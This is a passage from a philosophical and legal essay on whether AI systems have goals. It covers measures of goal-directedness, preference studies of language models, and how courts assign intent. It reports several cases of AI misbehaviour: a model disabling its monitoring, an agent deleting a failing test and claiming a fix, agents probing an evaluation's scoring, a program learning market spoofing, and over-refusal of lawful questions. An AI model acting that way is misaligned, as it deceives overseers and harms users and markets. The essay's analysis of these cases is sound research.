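In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models. They conclude that a language model fails the individuality condition, because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. Answering questions, for example, doesn't change a model's weights. A model also fails the norms condition, because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions and usually runs only when someone writes to it. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in tasks that have a purpose without having a purpose of its own.

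The asymmetry argument is weaker for a language model with tools. If a user gives it a long task, the system might work for hours, choosing which files to open and starting other programs without waiting for anyone. The individuality argument is much stronger, because the system doesn't build its processors or generate its electricity, and people repair it if it stops working.

Suppose we set up a language model to earn money by writing programs and to use the money to rent the servers it runs on. If it earns too little, the servers stop and nobody restarts it. It would then have to act to keep itself going, and information about its customers would have a positive value on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. Barandiaran and colleagues might say that it still buys its parts instead of making them. But animals can't make everything they need either, and people buy their food. I think such a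 system would be a borderline case, and hard to exclude without requiring agents to be made of something like living cells.

### Borrowed norms

Hamidi and Deacon argue that a system's norms are borrowed if an engineer supplies its reward. They say this applies even if the reward is for curiosity or empowerment, because the engineer chose that objective too. They trace the problem back through animals, whose rewards we might explain by the set points of their bodies, such as the temperature they need to maintain. We can explain those set points by evolution, but evolution needs things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain where the first norms came from. Hamidi and Deacon think the explanation has to end with a system that keeps itself going against the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of order to decay.

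This is a plausible account of where norms come from, but a norm's origin doesn't settle whose it is now. A woman might value honesty because her parents taught her to, and we wouldn't say that she has only borrowed the value. It may be hers because she can examine it and give it up. Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, while natural agents revise their final goals as well as their plans. They don't think that an agent's goals have to come from outside, and they don't require an agent to maintain itself. On their approach, a system that doesn't maintain itself could still come to own its goals by learning to revise them.

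A defender of Hamidi and Deacon could object that if the developers also trained the standard the system uses for the revision, that standard is borrowed too. But the woman judges her parents' values by standards that she learned from other people or inherited from her ancestors, so by this argument her values are also borrowed. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that her body, unlike the network, has needs of its own. That is a real difference in what is at stake for her, but most of her values have little to do with staying alive.

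A network may also borrow less of its purpose from its developers than it seems to. Once training is over, the software may never calculate the reward again, and the network may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a course, and the program learns to run to the right. If they then move the coin, the program may run straight past it. It has a persistent tendency to go right that nobody chose. Its survival doesn't depend on going right, so by the standard of self-maintenance it has no purpose of its own. Yet this tendency predicts its behaviour better than the purpose its developers intended, which was to reach the coin.

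## Does describing AI systems by goals predict what they do?

We can predict what the program that runs past the coin will do on a new course by assuming that its goal is to go right. Researchers have begun to measure how well goals predict the behaviour of AI systems, using small simulated worlds, towers of blocks and thousands of questions about what a language model would prefer. A goal usually predicts behaviour much better than chance in the kind of task that researchers inferred it from, but it can predict very badly in other kinds.

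### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test of whether a goal helps to predict behaviour into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An observer picks a utility function and works out how a system pursuing it would behave. The score is how much better this predicts the actual system's choices than assuming they are random.

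The observer can't assume that the system always makes the best choice, because a single mistake would then refute her. She allows for every level of competence, and at each level she assumes that the system is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this gives an option d the probability:

P(d) = e^(β·U(d)) / (sum of e^(β·U) over all the options)

Here U(d) is the expected utility of d, and β measures competence. If β is 0, the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The observer uses the β that best fits the behaviour.

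Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. With the best value of β, the goal of getting the cheese predicts exactly this 90 per cent, while random choice predicts 50 per cent. The score is:

MEG = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits

A mouse that goes the right way half the time scores 0 bits, one that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always goes the right way scores 1 bit. Scores add up over several choices, so a mouse that goes the right way 90 per cent of the time would score 5.3 bits over ten choices.

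The score is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect, so a football fan scores zero for the goal of making her team win, however reliably she wears her lucky scarf. But a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because a negative β predicts its choices just as well. The thermostat that the factory wired backwards therefore scores as highly as a working one for the goal of keeping the room warm. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

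They deal with Shah's twitching robot by choosing what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the robot's own movements, every system without randomness gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness. If it can depend only on something else in the world, such as the temperature of the room, the twitching robot scores zero. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. An observer has to pick an effect of the text, such as whether a program passes its tests, and if she picks the wrong one, she may miss a goal the model does have.

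MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a corner while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent move randomly more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. When they let an algorithm search for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the one they had set predicted its path better.

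Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compared how likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to come from picking a policy at random. In artificial worlds with ten states, the best clue to which process produced a policy was whether the policy stayed where it was. They also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on feedback about either one word-fragment in each text or all of them, as a rough counterpart to rare and frequent rewards. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activity. This shows that the difference in training affected that activity, but it falls far short of showing that either copy had a goal.

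### Ability and effort

A low score for goal-directedness could mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing it badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the average result the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Suppose a model has to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest tower it can. Two random blocks would give 15 cm on average, and the model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm. If it averages 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

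Everitt and colleagues estimated R_full by testing each ability alone. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. One measurement of an 8 cm block is therefore usually out by about 0.8 cm, but the average of sixteen is out by about 0.2 cm. To build the tallest tower, a model should measure each block many times. The other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random interference and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

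They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models didn't use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to get it to use its abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

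Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be balancing the task against other goals, such as keeping its answers short, much as an animal saves energy. That may be true, but a hidden goal can explain any shortfall, just as the exploratory drive could explain anything a rat learned. The explanation would be better supported if the models that write the shortest answers elsewhere also took the fewest measurements. Without such evidence, a rule that doesn't mention goals predicts the results just as well: models measure less when measuring is one step among several. The experiment also left out models trained to reason at length, because they often invented the environment's replies, so the scores may not apply to newer systems.

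### Coherent preferences

Everitt and colleagues gave models goals, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had deliberately given them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked each model which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

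A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they treated the utility of each event as varying randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, a model should choose x with probability Φ(1) = 0.84.

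This description fitted the larger models better than the smaller ones. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples of options would form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

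This is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because two numbers for each of the 500 events are enough to predict most of the choices across 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. But a model that had only learned which events people's writing treats as better could also give consistent answers. Consistency alone doesn't show that the model would act to bring about the events it picks.

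Other researchers doubt that the answers are stable. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), earlier studies that gave models questionnaires written for people got different results when they changed the language, the order of the questions or the format of the answers. Researchers adopted forced choices partly to avoid this. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences between films, defends forced choices, arguing that models evade open questions about values. It also cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who found that scores for how well a model matches a culture's values change a great deal with wording and format.

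Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. A person who has to say whether she prefers the number 17 or 23 will name one, even if she doesn't care which. Mazeika and colleagues reduce this problem by asking each question in both orders, so that a model that always answers "A" is counted as indifferent.

In stricter tests, models have to give amounts. If someone would pay £50 for a coat and £30 for a hat, she should want £20 to exchange the coat for the hat. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models for such judgements in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. But the models were judging what a person would pay, so the study tested how well they estimate somebody else's preferences, not whether they have consistent preferences of their own.

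### Would a model work for what it prefers?

People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models, asking about policies and about saving lives across different religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

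They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which version each came from.

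| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, despite 8,400 comparisons. A simple appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the result isn't due to the models already doing their best or the judges being unable to see a difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings.

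This is a serious problem for predicting conduct from forced choices, but it doesn't show that the models have no goals. A conscientious translator does equally good work whichever charity receives her fee, and developers train language models to do good work for any user. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. They did write worse when success would fund something harmful. A goal of avoiding harm would predict this, but so would a trained habit of resisting harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did a task. A preference may therefore predict what a model recommends without predicting how much effort it puts into a task.

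### A goal in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's behaviour and internal activity together in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97 per cent of its moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model hadn't merely learned to go in one direction, unlike the program that ran past the coin.

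Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. The goal in the prompt predicts most of what the model did, but its training, if they are right, better predicts its mistakes.

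Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity what was in each square of the grid. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually misplaced the goal, but by less than two squares on average. The model therefore seemed to have an imprecise map of the grid, and the researchers found that 58 per cent of its wrong moves were right according to that map.

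We would expect this from a system pursuing a goal with imperfect beliefs, but luck may account for part of it. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of looking right on an inaccurate map. In the most maze-like grids, where luck should help less, the figure was only 37 per cent.

A second probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time from its activity just before it answered, against 25 per cent for guessing. The probe correctly predicted all five of the next moves 7 per cent of the time from activity before the model began to reason, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about a plan.

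Being able to read a goal's location from a network doesn't show that this information steers the network. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity it produced for a grid where the goal was elsewhere. Its choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They leave open whether the encoded location causes the model's choices. The evidence for an inner goal here is still weak if the test is whether a small internal change redirects behaviour towards a new outcome.

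### What competence requires

A mathematical result suggests that capable systems should contain something like this map. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues consider a system that is given goals, some of which take many steps, in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can see. They prove that if the system achieves each goal nearly as often as any system could, its policy determines an approximate model of how its actions change the world. The model must be more accurate if the system is more reliable or can handle longer goals.

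The proof works by offering the system a choice of goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. A robot can press a red button and then try to get the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then try to get it to open more than k times. The robot should press blue if k is 20, because the door will almost certainly open more than 20 times, and red if k is 90. An observer can raise k and record where the robot switches from blue to red. A very capable robot will switch at about 70, so the observer can learn the probability that the lever works even if nobody can find that number in the robot's program.

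The theorem is about what an observer can work out from a policy. It doesn't require the system to store its model in any particular place or form, so a huge table of correct moves would meet its conditions. A system that handles only one-step goals needs no such model. The theorem assumes the goals come from outside the system, so it supports the claim that a competent system has something like beliefs, but not the claim that it has goals of its own.

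### Beliefs that change with the prompt

People normally use what they know about a person's or animal's beliefs, desires or actions to infer the others. If a hungry dog walks past a cupboard full of food, we can infer that it probably doesn't know the food is there, because we already know that hungry dogs want food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that we often know neither what a language model wants nor what it believes, so many combinations of beliefs and desires could explain its behaviour.

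They became interested in this because researchers want to build detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve something by causing a false belief. To check whether a detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Behaviour alone often doesn't show which label is right. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, and then play in the garden. This looks deceptive, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

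Role-play makes it harder to judge whether a model is being dishonest. In one standard test, a prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents. The agent would prefer to hide an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but it also described itself snapping to attention and wearing a mask of calm. The test would count this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model may have been writing fiction rather than lying. When they asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come from real users, the larger and newer ones mostly answered no.

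A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make it drop this identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini says it is Qwen after being told so, a researcher who remembers its usual answer might call this a lie, but it could be an honest mistake that the researcher caused.

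Smith and colleagues, like Dennett, judge mental language by how well it predicts, and they find some use for it. A programmer who realises that a model "thinks" she is using a different software tool can correct the prompt and get better code. Such descriptions often predict well within a single conversation, but less well when someone assumes that a belief the model showed in one conversation carries over to another, as researchers do when they label a statement a lie.

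One reply is to say that the model believes one thing in one kind of context and something else in another. This is legitimate, since people also behave differently at work and at home. But each extra condition makes the description longer, and a description that needs a separate entry for every prompt is no better than a list of what the model does.

Systems that use tools should be easier to interpret than models that only converse, whose statements are almost their only actions. If an agent reports that it fixed a bug, an observer can compare the report with the agent's log and find that it deleted the failing test. The observer would still need to vary the circumstances to find out whether the agent was hiding the deletion or had misdescribed it by mistake.

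### Lessons from research on apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers.

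Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar weaknesses. It relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions and has no clear theory of what scheming is. Researchers also describe results in mental terms that their evidence doesn't justify. If a prompt tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and the model then disables its monitoring, "the model schemed to protect its goal" is a much stronger claim than "the model followed an extreme instruction". To choose between them, researchers need to run the same test without the instruction.

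A single anecdote is enough to show that a system can disable its monitoring, and that gives its developers good reason to act before anyone establishes why it did. But the cause affects what they should do. They can remove an extreme instruction in an afternoon, while a tendency that appears without any instruction might require them to retrain the model.

Another defence is that mental words are hard to replace. Smith and colleagues point out that we can't describe strategic deception without them, because it means trying to make someone believe something. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring whether a model's behaviour changes as it becomes more obvious that researchers are testing it. The result would be useful whether or not anyone calls the model deceptive.

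In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept "as-if" descriptions of an AI system's goals and memory where its performance supports them. They hold that claims about real intentions, understanding or consciousness each need their own evidence. They warn that ordinary grammar blurs this distinction. Even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. Researchers can follow this advice and still use the word "goal", as long as they state what would count against the goal they ascribe.

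### Explaining an incident by a motive

Investigators use goals to explain real incidents as well as experiments. In an August 2026 incident report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed some agents' conduct mainly to a motive to understand how an evaluation scored them. What conduct would a goal-free account have predicted?

How well such descriptions predict behavior depends on the account of agency. Investigators could have used empowerment to predict which computers such agents could reach, but not which ones they would choose. A record of the agents' policy would have predicted their behavior only if someone had already seen them in similar situations. The definition by adaptation is more useful because investigators can test it by changing the consequences of an action and seeing whether the agents still take it. If the agents are looking for information about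 the scoring, they should mostly stop looking when the prompt explains it fully. If they want the answers to the test, they should keep looking even after that explanation.

Goals are valuable here as a source of predictions to test, even though an investigator could describe that experiment and its result without mentioning a motive. She could change thousands of things, and she chooses to change the information about scoring because of her hypothesis about the motive.

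### When the description changes the system

Some experiments bear on the worry that describing AI systems as goal-directed might help make them so. In *Taken Out of Context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained language models on statements about imaginary chatbots, for example that one called Pangolin answers in German, without including any examples of Pangolin's answers. When later asked to respond as Pangolin, a model could answer in German, but only if the training had included many rewordings of the description.

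In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in training text affect a model's general behaviour. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then gave the models situations in which an AI system could choose a good or a bad action. Bad choices became more common when the researchers added documents about badly behaved AI, while documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Further training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

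These effects are large, but the models were small by current standards and the tests mostly asked them to choose between written options. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that such choices may not predict what a model will do in a long task. Descriptions also don't always influence a model. Smith and colleagues discuss attempts to give models a false belief by training them on invented documents. These attempts sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, especially when the belief is implausible.

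Tice and colleagues also varied whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well, not whether the documents described them as having goals. To test the effect of goal language, researchers could write two sets of documents about the same behaviour. One would say that an AI system wanted to finish its task, so it looked for a way around an obstacle. The other would say that the system met the obstacle and tried other commands until one worked. If models trained on the first set persisted longer in unfamiliar tasks than models trained on the second, describing AI systems as having goals would have affected the behaviour it was meant to describe.

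## What do responsibility and moral status require of a definition?

People ascribe goals to each other to assign blame as well as to predict what they will do. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether she was aiming at him, saw the danger and carried on, or wasn't looking. The car may have taken the same path in all three cases, but the cases differ in what she knew and in what she would have done if he had been standing somewhere else. Courts now face similar questions about software that trades shares or answers users without supervision. Philosophers also ask whether switching off such software could wrong it.

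### Why courts ask about intention

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a scale of blame that criminal courts in England and the United States roughly share. For example, a killing is murder if the killer directly intended it and usually manslaughter if the killer was reckless. The last column of the table lists what a description of a system would need to include for a court to place the system on this scale.

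| Level | What the court must find | What the description must include |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The person acted in order to bring about the result | What the system was aiming at |
| Oblique intent | The person was aiming at something else, but knew that success would almost certainly bring about the result | That the system had some aim, and what it predicted |
| Recklessness | The person knowingly took an unreasonable risk | What risks the system predicted |
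| Negligence | The person ignored a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | What the system did, and what others could have foreseen |
| Strict liability | The person caused the harm | What the system did |

A goal-free description can therefore be enough for the bottom three levels, but not for the top two.

Even at the top of the scale, intending something is different from wanting it. Ashton discusses an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The man didn't want a corrupt mayor, but the court found that he intended to corrupt one, because the bribe was a means to his end. A system without feelings could in principle have this kind of intention.

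Oblique intent covers side effects. In a standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will die if the bomb works. Suppose the bomb has a 0.1 probability of going off. The passengers' deaths are then fairly unlikely when he plants it, but almost certain if his plan succeeds. Ashton's definition uses the second probability, so he still obliquely intends the deaths even though the bomb is unreliable.

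### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do. They worry that if a company is liable only when someone intended the harm, it might escape liability by giving the work to a program.

Ayres and Balkin's solution relies on two methods that courts already use. A court can ascribe an intention. For example, if a man knew that his act was almost certain to injure someone, the court treats him as if he had wanted the injury. A court can also apply an objective standard, which ignores what someone was thinking and compares what he did with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who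 design, train, host and use the program to standards of reasonable care. A firm that uses a program to manage its clients' money would owe them the same very high level of care as a human adviser.

Courts sometimes have a good reason to ask what a person was thinking. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that a man who sent threatening messages understood that they were threatening. Otherwise, people might avoid saying lawful things for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be afraid to speak. But fear might lead the program's developers to make it refuse lawful questions, and its users would then lose the answers. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't protect a malicious liar just because people want to listen to him. This is true, but it doesn't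 help a user whose harmless question the program refuses to answer.

One of their examples is a language model that invents a list of crimes when someone asks about a real person. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think this test makes no sense for a language model. They would treat the model like a badly designed product and ask whether its makers took reasonable care over training data, testing, filters and warnings. If the user publishes the list, the ordinary rules apply to her, because she has intentions.

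A victim can still lose under an objective standard. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because he hadn't shown that the company was negligent.

Courts also have to decide what a reasonable risk is for a program that does the same thing many times. Ashton points out that a tiny chance of harm can become large through repetition. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defaming someone, the chance of at least one defamatory answer in 10,000 is:

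1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

A risk that would be acceptable for one journalist writing one article may therefore be unacceptable for a program that answers millions of questions.

Ayres and Balkin's approach also assumes that a court can find somebody to hold liable. Shruti Rajagopalan questions this in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable person in that position. Requiring people to register the agents they run might solve this problem, but a better definition of an agent wouldn't.

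### Objectives without intentions

A legal definition can refer to goals without referring to intentions, beliefs or desires, as the European Union's AI Act (2024) does. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, the use its provider specifies. A regulator could therefore say that the program that ran past the coin had an implicit objective of going right, although its intended purpose was to reach the coin.

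This definition needs a notion of a goal, but only a thin one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly describe AI agents as acting towards goals without requiring mental states like ours. The Act's duties mostly depend on how risky a system's use is, and they fall on the companies that provide and deploy it, so little depends on identifying the system's objective correctly.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents without reference to goals, as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. This is a sensible way to pick out systems that could do a lot of damage. But the paper is about actions that would be illegal if a person did them, and for some offences, whether an action is illegal depends on the intention behind it.

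### Defining intention for a program

Ashton thinks we can ask what a program intended. An English judge once reminded a jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head to see what he intended, but engineers can look inside a program or run it again in different circumstances.

On his definition, a system directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and was aiming at it. The aim can be implicit, which requires only that some other available action was less likely to cause the result, so a court could find that the system intended the result without first identifying a goal.

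Taken literally, this condition is much too broad. A delivery robot that crosses a road has a small chance of hitting a cyclist, and it would have had none if it had stayed in its depot. Under this condition, if the robot foresaw the risk, it directly intended to hit a cyclist. Ashton notes a version of this problem when he says that a vehicle controlled using the condition might never leave the garage. As a definition, the condition also erases the difference between intention and recklessness.

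Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a better test. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. They ask whether Bob would still have had a reason to start the fire if a particular outcome were going to happen anyway. If a is what he did and a′ is something else he could have done, he intended the outcome when:

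EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with the outcome guaranteed)

Suppose the insurance pays £10,000 and the garage is worth £6,000 to him. The fire gains him £4,000, and doing nothing gains him nothing. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, doing nothing would gain him £10,000 and he would no longer prefer the fire, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still gain him nothing and he would still prefer the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

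Ward and colleagues also have a version that doesn't require knowing the system's utilities. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system behaves differently, much as Kenton and colleagues do to find agents. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program that had learned to run right, it kept running, so it had not been running to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course.

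They tried the same test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. This suggests that its earlier answer was meant to get him to call for help.

In another trial that went wrong, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. By the test's criterion, the model had therefore intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made the model realise what the text was, or made it care more about avoiding harm. The experimenters could have checked this by naming the explosive without adding that the user already knew how to make it.

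Ward and colleagues treat a different answer from GPT-4 as a different policy, although they admit that it is unclear how well these terms apply to language models. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm a cold room, because it leaves the heater off if the room is going to be warm anyway. For a court, a more serious problem is that the test covers only direct intent. Under this test, the man with the bomb did not intend to kill the passengers, so a court would also need Ashton's definition of oblique intent.

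### A trading program that cancels its orders

In the United States, a trader commits the offence of spoofing if she places an order intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so the cancellation alone doesn't prove that she intended to cancel when she placed the order.

Imagine that a firm tells a learning program to sell 10,000 shares for as much as it can. The price is £10.00. The program places an order to buy 50,000 shares at slightly less than that. Other traders take this as a sign of demand, and the price rises to £10.05. The program sells its shares and cancels its order. It has made an extra £500, and the pension fund that bought the shares has paid £500 too much. Nobody at the firm told the program to do this or knew that it would.

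On Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court could presume that the program intended to raise the price, since this was a foreseeable result of the order. It would then ask whether the firm had taken reasonable care. Human traders have used this trick for years, so a reasonable firm would probably have tested the program in a simulated market and watched for large orders that the program cancelled just after a sale. If the firm did neither, it should compensate the fund. Ayres and Balkin cite a similar proposal in a 2023 US Senate bill. The bill would have made firms liable for breaches of securities law, without proof of intention, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breaches.

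An expert using Ward and colleagues' test would rerun the program in a simulation. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone accepts the buy order before the program cancels it, which would cost the firm £10,000. The order then has an expected cost of £100 and an expected net gain of £400. In the simulation, the expert makes the price rise to £10.05 whether or not the program places the order. Placing it would still gain £400, but not placing it would now gain £500. If the program stops placing the order, it had been placing it to raise the price. If it continues, it may have been placing it to buy the shares. The expert could also make it impossible to cancel orders. If the program then stops placing them, it had been relying on being able to cancel.

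Neither experiment shows that the program intended the fund to lose money, because it would have placed the order even if the fund were going to lose £500 anyway. The loss could still be obliquely intended if the program predicted it. But a program that models only prices and orders may contain no prediction about the pension fund.

The two approaches can lead to different results. If the program discovered a new way to spoof despite thorough testing, a court might decide that the firm had been careful, even if an expert concluded that the program intended to mislead the market. The expert's conclusion wouldn't by itself make the firm liable. Ashton explains that an accomplice is normally guilty only if somebody else commits a crime, and a program can't commit one. But if the firm kept running the program after learning of the expert's conclusion, it could no longer claim not to know what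 the program was doing.

Singapore's Court of Appeal used another method in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about trades that programs made at roughly 250 times the market price. The programs followed fixed rules, so the court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote them. This method wouldn't work for a program that learned to spoof by itself, since its programmers may never have thought about spoofing.

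The objective standard is better for compensating the pension fund. It requires an account of what the program could do and what the firm could have foreseen, which a goal-free definition based on control can help provide. A court needs the experiments on intention to decide whether the program was spoofing or had placed its orders in order to trade and later cancelled them. These experiments rely on the definition by adaptation, but their findings concern what the orders were for.

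In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a set of factors that would let courts combine such evidence to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This would not make the system a legal person. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate the question of whether something has rights from that of how a court assigns intent and responsibility.

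### Agency as a social relation

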